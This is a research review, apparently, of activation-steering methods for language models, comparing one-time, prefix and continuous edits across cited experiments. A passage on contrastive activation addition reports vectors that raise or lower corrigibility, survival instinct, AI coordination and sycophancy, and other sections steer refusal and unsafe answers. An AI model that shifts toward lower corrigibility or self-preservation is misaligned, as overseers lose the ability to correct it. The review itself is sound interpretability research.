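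Larger models can recover random text from one position too. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put one trained vector in front of the text, as if it were an extra token. With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B could predict up to 1,568 tokens of a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, with at least 99% accuracy. In random text, the earlier words barely help predict the next one, so most of the information must come from the trained vector.

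The limit seems to depend more on the amount of information than on the distance from the vector. A token that the model gives probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so a surprising token carries more information than a predictable one. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector reduced the total by about 4,900 bits on books and 4,500 on random words, even though the book passages were twice as long.

However, Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while giving the model the correct earlier tokens. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output in *Progressive Cramming*, vectors trained on 1,568 tokens averaged only about 40% accuracy, compared with 99.96% with the correct earlier tokens. In other Llama runs with about 99% accuracy, the errors were concentrated at the first two tokens, and one early mistake made everything after it wrong.

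Tarasov and colleagues avoided this by adding the next token to the target only once the model could reproduce all the earlier ones. Their vectors made Llama-3.1-8B generate an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake. This is strong evidence that one position can influence more than the next few words. The end of the text also doesn't fail first, as it should if the vector's influence simply faded, though later tokens have the advantage of more text before them.

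*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that a frozen model given trained input vectors can produce many correct tokens in a single pass, without any previously generated words to attend to.

Exact control of this kind can seriously harm a model's other abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues placed a trained vector in front of the original text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the best continuation of a passage fell from 61.91% to 40.80%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero, whereas a random vector did little damage. Blocking attention to the trained vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on the passages, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The early layers apparently used the vector in a way that both recovered the text and disrupted normal processing.

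These results are still far from ordinary steering. The GPT-2 experiments used a small model and sentences of at most 128 tokens, and each sentence needed its own vector. Later experiments used larger models and longer texts but still fit a new vector to each text. The researchers also had to know the exact output in advance. Someone who wants a cheerful reply doesn't have the reply yet, and a vector for cheerfulness has to work with many prompts and answers. The recovery experiments show that one position can hold enough information for such control, but they don't show that averaging examples will find a vector that provides it.

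### Changing the sentiment of a sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters took a step towards concepts by doing arithmetic with their sentence vectors. They found a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and business reviews and took the difference in means. To make a positive review negative, they added this difference to the review's own vector:

z_new = z_review + λ · (mean z_negative − mean z_positive)

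The number λ sets the strength. They added z_new at layer 7, at the first step only. Two of their examples show how the output changes:

| λ | From positive to negative | From negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the taste is excellent! | the desserts were very bland. |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | "bitter" and "taste", repeated several times | the desserts were very tasty. |
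| 2.0 | the taste is unpleasant. | the desserts were very tasty. |

The dessert example helps separate the two routes by which the edit can affect later words. The outputs for λ = 1.0 and λ = 1.5 both begin with "the desserts were very" and differ at the fifth word. Because the text before that word is identical, the difference must have come through the stored keys and values of the first token. The distance is short, but the example shows that an early edit can change a later word without changing the opening.

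Other examples were less successful. At λ = 2.0, a sentence about finding good local places while travelling became "it was always going to be a long time." This is arguably more negative, but it no longer mentions places or travel. Subramani and colleagues found that high strengths often hurt fluency and made the model repeat words or phrases. Changing sentences from negative to positive usually worked better than the reverse.

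They measured success with a sentiment classifier and used BLEU to check how much of the original sentence remained. In balancing the two, the method was comparable to an earlier system trained specifically for the task, and it stayed competitive with only 10 examples of each kind. More specialised methods did much better. The 2026 retrospective describes the sentiment direction as reliable, which seems too strong given the examples that lost their meaning.

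These results are also weak evidence about controlling tone in a long response. The reviews are short, and changing one adjective is often enough to reverse their sentiment. Each edit also includes a vector optimised to reproduce that particular review, which helps preserve the rest of the sentence. That vector is absent when a sentiment vector is added to an ordinary prompt.

### Steering tense and aspect

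*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* studies how to steer full sentences with vectors for two grammatical concepts, so the researchers don't need to know the target sentence in advance. The concepts are tense (past, present or future) and aspect, which distinguishes forms such as "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven". The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

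The vectors were read from whole sentences. For a sentence of N tokens, the researchers combined the hidden states as

h = (1/√N) Σ h_i

which is a compromise between a sum and an average. Probes on this combined state identified tense almost perfectly and aspect with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The final token alone was slightly less informative. For each tense or aspect, the researchers then computed a direction from the mean state of its sentences, adjusted for how the states varied within that group.

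They added the direction to the last token at every generation step. In ordinary generation software, this is a continuous edit from the final prompt token onward. The vector comes from all the tokens of finished sentences but is added to one new token at a time, so the reading and writing positions differ.

In one task, the models had to write any sentence they liked. In another, they had to repeat a sentence after seeing two examples of repetition. Success meant that the output had the intended tense or aspect, contained a verb and did not repeat itself too much. These are the success rates for free sentences:

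| Model | Tense | Aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 51% |

The figures come from the best layer and strength for each case, so they are somewhat optimistic. Aspect may be harder partly because it often takes several words to express, as in "has been driving". When the prompt called for a different tense or aspect, steering succeeded much less often. The success rate was at best 73%, for tense in Qwen, and as low as 18% for aspect in both models.

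The success rates also don't measure changes of topic. When asked for a random sentence, the unsteered Llama model wrote "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." This sentence is already in the present tense, so steering towards the present should have changed nothing. Instead, the steered model wrote a first-person introduction of a 25-year-old student at an American university. Two other prompts also produced sentences about being 25 years old. The present-tense vector apparently contains more than tense, or makes the model more likely to start with a particular opening, such as "I am".

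The researchers measured these changes with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a language model's vectors for their words. Similarity between steered and unsteered outputs averaged 0.56 for free sentences and 0.69 for repetition. It was highest, at 0.77, for a task that required changing a sentence's tense or aspect. The examples in the prompt probably helped the model stay on topic.

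### Eight ways to edit "It is snowing"

To see how much the writing position matters, the researchers steered Llama towards the past tense while it repeated "It is snowing." They changed only which tokens received the vector:

| Tokens edited | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| End of the sentence in the prompt | It is snowing. |
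| Final prompt token | It is snowing. |
| Last token at every generation step | It was a day… |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |

This was a small qualitative case study, with two target tenses and three sentences for each of the tasks that had examples in the prompt. It can't give success rates for the different positions, but it shows how they can lead to different results.

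During generation, the successful edit was at "It", where the model uses the hidden state to choose between "is" and "was". An edit at "is" comes too late because the model has already written the verb. For a sentence with one verb, a single edit just before it was better than an edit at every step.

The continuous edit produced a past-tense verb, but the model then strayed from the sentence it was supposed to repeat. The study's success measure doesn't check whether the output repeats the sentence faithfully, so it could count such an output as a success if the rest of it was fluent. High success rates for continuous steering can therefore include outputs with this kind of damage.

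The researchers repeated the test on a task where the examples changed past tense into present. The prompt contained "It was snowing.", and the unsteered model correctly answered "It is snowing." Editing just before the generated verb again produced "It was snowing.", but no edit in the prompt worked, even when applied to all the verb tokens. They suggest that early edits are harder here because changing the tense requires more complex processing than repetition. A simpler explanation may be that the verb in the prompt was already in the past tense, so pushing it further toward the past did not change the answer.

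The failure at the final prompt token seems to support premise 1. The model uses that state to choose "It", which is the right first word in either tense, and the edit had no visible effect on the verb one token later. In GPT-2, however, one edit at the start could determine every verb in a sentence. The difference may be due to the vectors, since researchers optimised GPT-2's for the position where they added them, while the tense vector came from an average over whole sentences. Optimising a past-tense vector at the final prompt token, across many sentences, would test whether the position or the vector caused the failure.

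## How long the effect of one early edit lasts

According to premise 3, the effect of a single edit weakens as the response grows. The usual explanation is that each new token takes some of the model's attention, leaving less for the edited token. Experiments find that traces of early tokens fade from the hidden states. But the behaviour caused by an edit can outlast its trace, because the model continues from text that the edit has already changed.

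### The dilution argument

Suppose someone edits the last token of a 50-token prompt. If the model spread its attention evenly, that token would get 1/50 of the attention weight, or 2%. After 500 more tokens it would get 1/550, or about 0.18%, so the edit would contribute one-eleventh as much to an attention head's output as it did at the start.

A five-token prefix would hold 5/550 of the attention weight by then, or 0.9%. If the edit continued to the end, 501 of the 550 tokens would carry it, or 91%. So with even attention, the effect of an edit fades if it is made once and builds up if it continues. Belitsky and colleagues give one reason to change the stored keys and values only once, which is that small changes at many steps can compound and damage the text.

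By the same arithmetic, an ordinary instruction that takes up three of the 50 prompt tokens would fall from 6% of the attention weight to 0.55%. Yet models often follow such an instruction to the end of a long response, because attention is uneven and the instruction's influence doesn't depend only on attention to its original tokens.

### Why real attention is uneven

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of scores, so moderate differences in score make large differences in weight. If the edited token's score is 5 higher than every other token's, its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times theirs. Among 550 tokens, it then gets 148/(148 + 549), or 21%, of the attention, instead of the 0.18% it would get if all scores were equal.

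Gaps of this size are common in trained models. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Before training, the median gap was about 2, so the largest weight was roughly 7 to 10 times the smallest. After training, it was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3, so the largest weight was tens of millions of times the smallest. The assumption that attention is spread evenly therefore fits an untrained model much better than a trained one.

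A large weight doesn't always mean a large influence, though. Trained models often put much of their attention on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink, and this token contributes little information. Xiang therefore measured fading in the hidden states themselves. Two different prompts came before the same human-written passage, and the difference between the two sets of hidden states showed how much of the prompt remained after t tokens. It shrank roughly as

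difference ∝ t^(−a)

with a between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models, beyond the first layers. Between token 100 and token 1,000, the difference would fall to somewhere between 20% and 28% of its size. A strict 1/t rule would leave 10%.

So there is real fading, but it is slower than the simple argument predicts. One reason may be relay: later tokens pick up some information from the prompt, and tokens after them can attend to those as well. Xiang proved that relay can slow the decay only by logarithmic factors in the long run. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, the difference is at most

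C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The constant C is so large in trained models that the bound is too loose to be useful at the lengths Xiang tested, up to about 2,000 tokens, so the measured rates are better evidence of how long the effect lasts.

Xiang's results may still overstate how much the effect of a steering edit fades. The passages were unrelated to the prompts, so attending back to the prompts was of little use to the models. It may be more useful when a model is halfway through a polite reply. Xiang also compared prompts rather than edits, and the effect of a steering vector could fade at a different rate.

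*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracks how much attention one head of LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat, over 12 conversations. The share of attention dropped sharply between turns but stayed roughly level within each turn. If attention to an edited token follows the same pattern, a one-time edit might keep most of its effect throughout one response but lose much of it when the user writes again. However, this evidence comes from a single head, chosen to illustrate the drop.

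### How altered text keeps a behaviour going

The effect of an early edit could continue through the generated text even if its trace in the hidden states disappeared. As a polite reply gets longer, attention to the edited token falls, but there is more polite text for the model to continue from.

By Xiang's theorem, once t is large enough, two prompts followed by the same text give nearly the same probabilities for the next word. Over a short stretch, then, the text determines what comes next almost regardless of the prompt. Over a long stretch, however, small influences add up. If the influence on each word is c/t, it totals about 2.3c from token 100 to token 1,000, and another 2.3c from token 1,000 to token 10,000. A direct effect too small to notice on any one word could still affect, for example, the length of a response.

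The generated text can sustain a behaviour after an early edit only if the behaviour shows in the first words and those words make more of it likely. A case where this failed is one of the clearest pieces of evidence for premise 3.

### One Italian word was not enough

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared schedules for changing the language, safety and formality of answers from Mistral 7B. For each step of the response, they built a separate vector by taking the attention-head outputs after examples with a property and subtracting the outputs after examples without it. They added these vectors to every head in every layer, either at the first step only or at every step, with a strength that stayed constant or fell linearly to zero.

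| Property | First step only | Constant strength |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, French, Spanish | Almost no success | Strong, even at low strength |
| Chinese | Almost no success | Improves with strength |
| Unsafe answers | Weak | Improves with strength |
| Informal style | Weak | Improves with strength |
| Safe answers, formal style | High, but the model writes this way by default | High, even at low strength |

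The first-step edit succeeded only for properties the output already had without steering. For the other properties, the declining schedule kept most of the effect of constant steering and generally harmed fluency less.

In one example, the prompt asked in English for two types of desert biomes, and the model should have answered in Italian, "Due tipi di biomi desertici…" ("due" means "two"). The first-step edit did produce "Due", but the model continued as if it were the English word, with "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by extreme temperature". When the edit was four times as strong, the answer was in English from the first word. Constant steering produced an Italian answer, but at four times the strength the answer became nonsense.

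Here the text route failed because the one word the edit changed was ambiguous. "Due" after an English question is weak evidence that the reply is in Italian, and what remained of the edit in the stored states was too weak to make up for that. The result is evidence against relying on a single token when one word can't establish the behaviour, but it doesn't show that every later token needs an edit.

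Scalena and colleagues' own adaptive method suggests that far fewer would do. At each step it runs the model with and without strong steering and compares the two sets of next-word probabilities, restricted to the likeliest words:

strength at step i = min( KL(p_i ‖ p_i steered), 2 )

The KL divergence is zero when the steered and unsteered models predict the same probabilities, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose that at the first step the unsteered model gives Italian words a probability of 5% and English words 95%, while steering reverses these figures. The divergence is 2.65, so the method uses the maximum strength of 2. A few words later, the unsteered model might give Italian 90% and the steered one 95%. The divergence is then only 0.02, so the method barely edits the hidden state.

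In tests that combined a change of language with unsafe answers, the steering strength fell sharply after the first few tokens. The language edit weakened as soon as the model had written a few complete words in the new language. The model seems to have needed two or three more Italian words after "Due". A prefix of perhaps five tokens could have supplied them, but Scalena and colleagues did not test one.

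### A reasoning trigger that works best at the first step

When people ask a model for only the answer, it often fails mathematics problems that it could have solved step by step. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* that one edit at the first generation step could make models reason anyway.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, they looked for the features whose activity at the first generation step changed most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then used the prompt that asked for a direct answer and switched on one to ten of these features at the first step only.

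| Model | Accuracy, direct prompt | With first-step edit | Step-by-step prompt | Average tokens, direct and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 17, 83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 12, 53 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 14, 357 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 32, 141 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 6, 243 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 5, 101 |

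On GSM8K, a single edit was enough to produce a worked solution of 50 to 350 tokens, so its effect lasted well beyond the next word. The opening word probably explains much of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely first tokens on these problems without the edit were pieces of an answer, such as "$" or "16". With the edit, the most likely first token was "Let", which commonly begins an explanation. That fits the experiments in which changing only the first word altered accuracy on math problems or the length of reasoning.

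He and colleagues also moved the edit to later steps in Llama-3.1-8B. When they switched on only the single best feature, the edit lost most of its effect as soon as it came after the first step, and accuracy soon returned almost to that of the unedited model. When they switched on ten features, the effect weakened gradually as the delay increased.

This result concerns when an edit works rather than how long its effect lasts, although it looks like fading. A direct answer can be over in about three tokens, so a late edit often comes after the model's number is already fixed. The edit would then fail even if its effect never faded.

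By contrast, timing hardly mattered in Vitenko's experiments on shortening reasoning. Edits at paragraph breaks saved 49% of tokens when they began at the first break, and 52%, 47% and 44% when Vitenko delayed them by 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Unedited responses averaged 3,856 tokens, so even the longest delay left plenty of paragraphs in which the edits could reduce expressions of self-doubt. An early edit has an advantage over a later one when the model makes the relevant choice early.

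He and colleagues also found evidence that a behaviour can last without a lasting signal. Even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the trigger feature peaked early in the response and then decayed quickly, while the reasoning continued. Other features may have stayed active, though. Suppressing 25 reasoning features in Qwen3-4B throughout the prompt and response reduced accuracy with a step-by-step prompt from 61.1% to 12.1%, though the responses stayed long. Because the features were suppressed the whole time, this result doesn't show which steps depended on them.

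The choice of vector also made a large difference. He et al. built a standard difference-in-means vector from last-token states with and without the request for reasoning, and added it at the same first step. In Llama-3.1-8B it worked nearly as well as the selected feature, with 68.4% accuracy. In Gemma-3-4B it reached only 16.2%, against 74.0% for the selected features, and in Qwen3-4B it had practically no effect. So a one-time edit can fail because of its vector, even if a better vector would work at the same position and step. The same could be true of Scalena et al.'s result.

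### Matching an added instruction with one edit

Zhu and Zhu make the most developed case against premise 3. Their schedule, Prefix Steering, edits the final prompt token and sometimes the next few tokens, then stops. They start by comparing steering with a written instruction, which also enters the model only once. If editing an existing token could affect attention as an added token does, there would be less reason to think steering must continue.

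They prove that it can, for one attention head. Take a head in which the last prompt token has weight 2 and value 4, and all earlier tokens together have weight 7 and an average value of 2. (Real values are vectors, but one number is enough here.) Now add an instruction token with weight 1 and value 10. The head's output becomes

(7×2 + 2×4 + 1×10) / (7 + 2 + 1) = 3.2

An edit to the last prompt token can produce the same output without the new token. It gives the last token the two tokens' combined weight, 2 + 1 = 3, and their weighted average value, (2×4 + 1×10)/3 = 6. The output is then (14 + 18)/10 = 3.2, as before.

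The edit must therefore change the value and the weight by the right amounts at the same time. Let h_t be the state of the last prompt token and h_p that of the instruction token, with weights a_t and a_p. The edit is

r = a_p/(a_t + a_p) · (h_p − h_t) + c·z

The first part moves the state partway towards the instruction token, here by one third, which changes the value from 4 to 6. The second part corrects the weight by moving the state along a direction z that changes the token's key but not its value, and c sets how far. In the example the weight must rise from 2 to 3, so the attention score must rise by ln(3/2), about 0.41. A suitable z is usually easy to find because a head's value vector has far fewer numbers than a hidden state, so many directions don't affect it.

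### What the proof holds fixed

Zhu and Zhu caution that this calculation proves little on its own. It holds the query and all other hidden states fixed, and it leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. In a running model, an edit in one layer changes the states in every layer above it, including the queries.

All the heads in a layer also receive the same edit. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads in which each could match the added token separately, but no single edit works for both. In other cases, the errors of different heads cancel when the layer combines their outputs. So an exact match for a whole layer may or may not exist, and the proof doesn't extend to a whole response.

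Within one head, the most important limit for premise 3 is that the edit is matched to one particular query, and each new word has a new query. Zhu and Zhu show that the match holds as long as the query doesn't change along two directions. One is the difference between the keys of the instruction token and the last prompt token, which determines how attention divides between them. The other is the change the edit makes to the key. A query with 128 numbers can therefore vary in at least 126 directions without affecting the match. If it changes along those two directions, the possible error grows in proportion to the change.

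These conditions are stricter with several edited tokens or a longer instruction, because the relative weights of all those tokens have to stay the same. For m instruction tokens and k edited tokens, there can be up to m + k sensitive directions, and a later query can break the match along any of them. One instruction token and one edited token give the two directions above, while one instruction token and ten edited tokens can give eleven.

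Zhu and Zhu checked this in the open model OLMo 3 7B, using its actual attention computation. For 100 examples, they fitted edits to imitate added instructions, then varied the query and the number of tokens. The error was very small when the query stayed within the allowed directions and grew as the query moved away from them. The error also tended to be larger with more edited tokens or longer instructions.

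This result undermines the assumption that repeating a vector must make its effect more reliable as the text changes. It doesn't show that editing more tokens gives worse control of behaviour, because the error measures how closely an edit imitates a particular instruction. An edit could imitate the instruction badly and still make the reply polite.

The experiments on behaviour use ordinary difference-in-means vectors rather than the edit from the proof, which would have to be computed separately for each prompt. Zhu and Zhu describe the two kinds of edit as highly correlated in their main text but, more cautiously, as partially aligned in an appendix, where they compare them only for the safety vector in OLMo 3 7B. The theory makes it plausible that a brief edit could work like an instruction, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

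### Exchanging positions for strength

If a weak edit covers many tokens, how strong would an edit at one of them have to be to have the same effect? Let S be the set of edited positions and λ the strength at each. With the attention weights a_i held fixed, the edit shifts the head's output in proportion to λ times the total weight on S. An edit of strength β at position j alone shifts it in proportion to β·a_j. Setting the two equal gives

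β* = λ · Σ a_i / a_j

where the sum runs over all positions in S. If the chosen token holds 5% of the weight on the edited positions and λ is 0.1, then β* = 0.1/0.05 = 2. Other cases with λ = 0.1 look like this:

| Edited positions | Chosen token's share of their weight | β* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with uneven weights | 75% | 0.13 |
| 2, with uneven weights | 25% | 0.4 |
| 20, with equal weights | 5% | 2 |
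| 128, with equal weights | 0.8% | 12.8 |
| 500, with equal weights | 0.2% | 50 |

The equal-weight rows are another form of the dilution argument. A continuous edit covers more tokens as the response grows, so one early edit would need increasing strength to match it. No fixed value of β can do so throughout the response unless attention favours the early token enough to make up for the difference.

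The formula is also only approximate, because an edit changes attention weights as well as values. Suppose that adding r once raises a token's attention score by c. The difference between the two outputs is then at most

(|c|/4) · [ D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)·‖W_V r‖ ]

where D is the largest distance between any two values and W_V r is the change in value from adding r once. The β² term means that the guarantee gets much weaker when one token has to replace hundreds. The change in weights can be useful, however. With c = 0.5 and β = 2, the edited token's weight grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, which offsets some of the dilution.

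In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared single-token edits with an edit of strength 0.1 at 128 positions. Of the single-token strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They don't recommend it as the best strength for steering, because imitating a continuous edit exactly might also reproduce its side effects.

In practice the exchange is incomplete. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, the largest steering factor for LLaMA was 80 both at the last prompt token alone and over all the response tokens. The Gemma results follow the same pattern.

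### One token, five tokens or the whole response

Zhu and Zhu's main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three tasks were about the character of a response: refusing harmful requests, answering negative text positively and answering impolite text politely. Two were about the format of the final answer to a math problem. For each task, Zhu and Zhu edited one token, five tokens or every token from the final prompt token on, and compared these edits with a written instruction and no intervention.

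The researchers tested two kinds of edit. One adds a vector to the hidden state, as usual. The other, COAST, rotates the hidden state to a chosen angle with the vector without changing the state's length. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour. To measure any loss of capability, they ran the steered models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, or counted correct answers in the mathematics tasks.

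Editing only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control that editing the whole response gave, and preserved more of the model's ability. In OLMo 3 7B, editing a short prefix achieved most of the full edit's safety. Lengthening the prefix added modest control but reduced the model's ability more. Making the full edit stronger improved safety only a little further and substantially reduced accuracy.

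Written instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, but steering did better than they did on safety and on answers in plain text.

Zhu and Zhu also asked whether gradually weakening the edit would be better than stopping it. In OLMo 3 7B they compared the prefixes with these schedules:

| Schedule | Strength at step t |
|---|---|
| Prefix of k tokens | Constant for the first k steps, then 0 |
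| Linear decay | Falls in a straight line to 0 |
| Exponential decay | Starting strength × e^(−t/128) |
| Scalena and colleagues' method | Depends on how much steering would change the next word |
| ACT, another adaptive method | 12 × (1 − a probe's score for the behaviour) |

Under exponential decay, the edit still has 37% of its strength after 128 tokens and 5% after 384. Editing only a short prefix was competitive with all these schedules. Editing one token usually preserved the most ability, and editing five gave stronger control with some extra loss of ability. Several of the longer schedules gave more control in some settings, but none was consistently better on both control and ability.

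These results call for some caution because full and prefix edits had to share a layer, and the researchers tried only four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They chose each strength to give the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's original score. If a full edit works best at 0.3, this search would miss it, which gives an advantage to schedules that tolerate a wider range of strengths.

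The judge gave each response a single label, and responses in the three character tasks were at most 512 tokens long. A single label can't show whether politeness held steady or faded in the second half. Safety is the least demanding test of how long an edit's effect lasts, because a refusal usually depends on its opening. Politeness and sentiment are better tests, and scoring the beginning, middle and end of each response separately would improve them.

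### An answer format that appears after the reasoning

The format tasks are the strongest evidence that an early edit can affect text late in a response. The model had to solve a competition mathematics problem from MATH-500 and end with the line "The answer is…", with the answer either boxed or in plain text. The reasoning came before this line, and a response could be up to 4,096 tokens long. The judge did not consider whether the answer was correct, and accepted the format only if it appeared on its own as the last line.

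Zhu and Zhu found that a brief edit at the start of a response still affected its last line. They computed each difference in means from the final prompt tokens of 50 problems, with and without a format instruction. They chose layers and strengths on another 50 problems and tested the edits on the remaining 400.

The plain-text task is the more convincing of the two because models tend to put mathematical answers in a box anyway. An edit towards plain text has to overcome that tendency after all the reasoning, when dilution should have left little of the edit's effect. Written instructions were less effective here, which suggests that the task was not trivial.

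This result contradicts a strong version of premise 3, in which the effect of one edit is gone after a few sentences. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the effect fades but doesn't disappear. The format of an answer is a single choice made at one point, so a small remaining effect may be enough to change it. Keeping a tone or a language for 4,000 tokens requires many correct choices, and the model has some chance of getting each one wrong.

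Continuous edits still give stronger control in some cases. Zhu and Zhu report this for several settings, and Scalena and colleagues found it for every property the model didn't already show. Repeated edits at the final layer also improved accuracy on GSM8K where a first-word edit did not. Zhu and Zhu conclude that the right duration depends on the task, and call for tests on longer responses and on behaviour that needs control at several stages.

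### Stored states or written words

Zhu and Zhu leave open how a brief edit has a lasting effect. The edit may put the model into what they call a "persistent latent or belief-like state" that guides the rest of the response, or it may act through the words the model generates.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) offers some evidence about the first possibility, although it follows an edit through layers rather than through a response. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving every other change in place. If the layers in between had turned the edit into a self-sustaining state, the effect on the answer would have survived. In all 14 cases tested, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

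So the edit's effect doesn't quickly become independent of the added vector, at least on these short word tasks. The stored-state explanation could still hold, because in a normal one-time edit nobody subtracts the vector, and the altered keys and values stay available to later tokens. Whether they affect later tokens enough to matter probably varies, as the contrasting results of Berg and Kaiser and of Vitenko suggest.

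Researchers could settle the question for the format tasks with Berg and Kaiser's method, by rerunning the same text without the edit up to just before the final line. If the model still used the plain format, the written reasoning must have been enough to carry the effect. If it returned to the boxed format, the effect must have depended on the edited token's stored keys and values, thousands of tokens after the edit.

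## What editing every position gains and costs

Adding the same steering vector at every new token makes it less important whether the effect of earlier edits has faded. But most tokens in a response don't need steering, and the vector affects the model's choice of those tokens too.

### A vector from one answer letter

Contrastive activation addition, published in 2023, probably helped make continuous editing popular. Earlier, Alexander Turner and colleagues had computed a vector from a single pair of prompts and added it at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports that this method didn't work consistently across behaviours or prompts. The newer method used hundreds of pairs and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Because the researchers changed both the number of pairs and the positions, their success doesn't show that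 the extra positions were necessary.

Each pair is one multiple-choice question ending in either A or B in brackets. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The letter for "yes" counts as corrigible (willing to accept correction), and the letter for "no" counts as the opposite. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the letter and took the difference between the means for corrigible and opposite answers over all the pairs.

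This is a good test of premise 2 because the vector comes from a single token. The next token is a closing bracket whichever letter comes before it, so a state that served only the next token would contain little about the behaviour. Yet the vector changed open-ended answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 scored how much of each behaviour the answers showed, on a ten-point scale, and these are the averages over 50 questions:

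| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a small reward now | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Adding the vector raised six of the seven scores, by very different amounts, but did not raise the refusal score. The vector may work because the letter commits the model to an answer. When the researchers let the model continue after a given letter, it typically justified that choice, so the information in the hidden state at the letter is useful for generating later tokens.

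The result counts against premise 2, since a vector read at one letter worked at many other kinds of token. It doesn't settle premise 4, because the researchers didn't try editing fewer tokens.

They also reported that steering caused little loss of general ability. They tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 570 two-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would give 0.5, so in the worst case, steering removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. The model also answered with single letters, so the test couldn't detect damage that builds up over a paragraph.

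GPT-4 and human readers both found that open-ended text got worse when the edits were stronger. The researchers attributed this limit to their editing schedule and suggested that editing fewer, better-chosen tokens might give more control for the same amount of change.

### The advice to steer at every step

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of more than 130 papers, recommends steering at every step. It also concludes that the field still needs benchmarks for thorough comparisons between methods. Its recommendation is therefore a judgement based on varied studies, and is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only which steps are steered.

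The experiment in which a first-step edit failed to produce an Italian answer is the best support for the advice among those described so far. Zhu and Zhu's results on answer formats are evidence against treating the advice as a general rule.

The survey lists low impact on capabilities as an advantage of steering. It also says the methods need to handle long text and preserve general abilities better before they are practical. Most of the costs below appear in long text.

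### Why a constant push causes repetition

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) tried to make Gemma models reason step by step by adding the vector for one sparse-autoencoder feature. In Gemma-2-2B, a constant strength of 600 made the model write only "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 kept some accuracy but did worse than a strength that fell over time.

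Suppose the edit multiplies the odds of "Since" by 150 at every step. It might raise the probability of "Since" as the first word from 10% to 94%, as intended. But it would also raise the probability of "Since" as the second word from, say, 1% to 60%. Once the word has appeared twice, that repetition makes a third occurrence more likely.

Xie's solution was to reduce the strength quickly:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

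With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength is 400 at the first step, 79 at the second, 25 at the third and about 1 at the eighth, which is nearly the same as editing only the opening. With a decaying edit, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, counting a correct answer anywhere in the output. Adding "Since" to the prompt gave 18.4%, so almost all of the benefit could have come from the opening word. Continuing at full strength only did harm.

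### Changes to words that needed none

A constant edit can also alter ordinary words in text that still reads well, which is harder to notice than repetition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Steer Where It Matters*, where they tried to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture.

They first let the model write a description without steering. They then fed it the same description again with steering on, and calculated for each token

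ΔNLL_t = log P(token t, unsteered) − log P(token t, steered)

A token whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 gets a score of 0.69, and a token whose probability stays the same gets 0.

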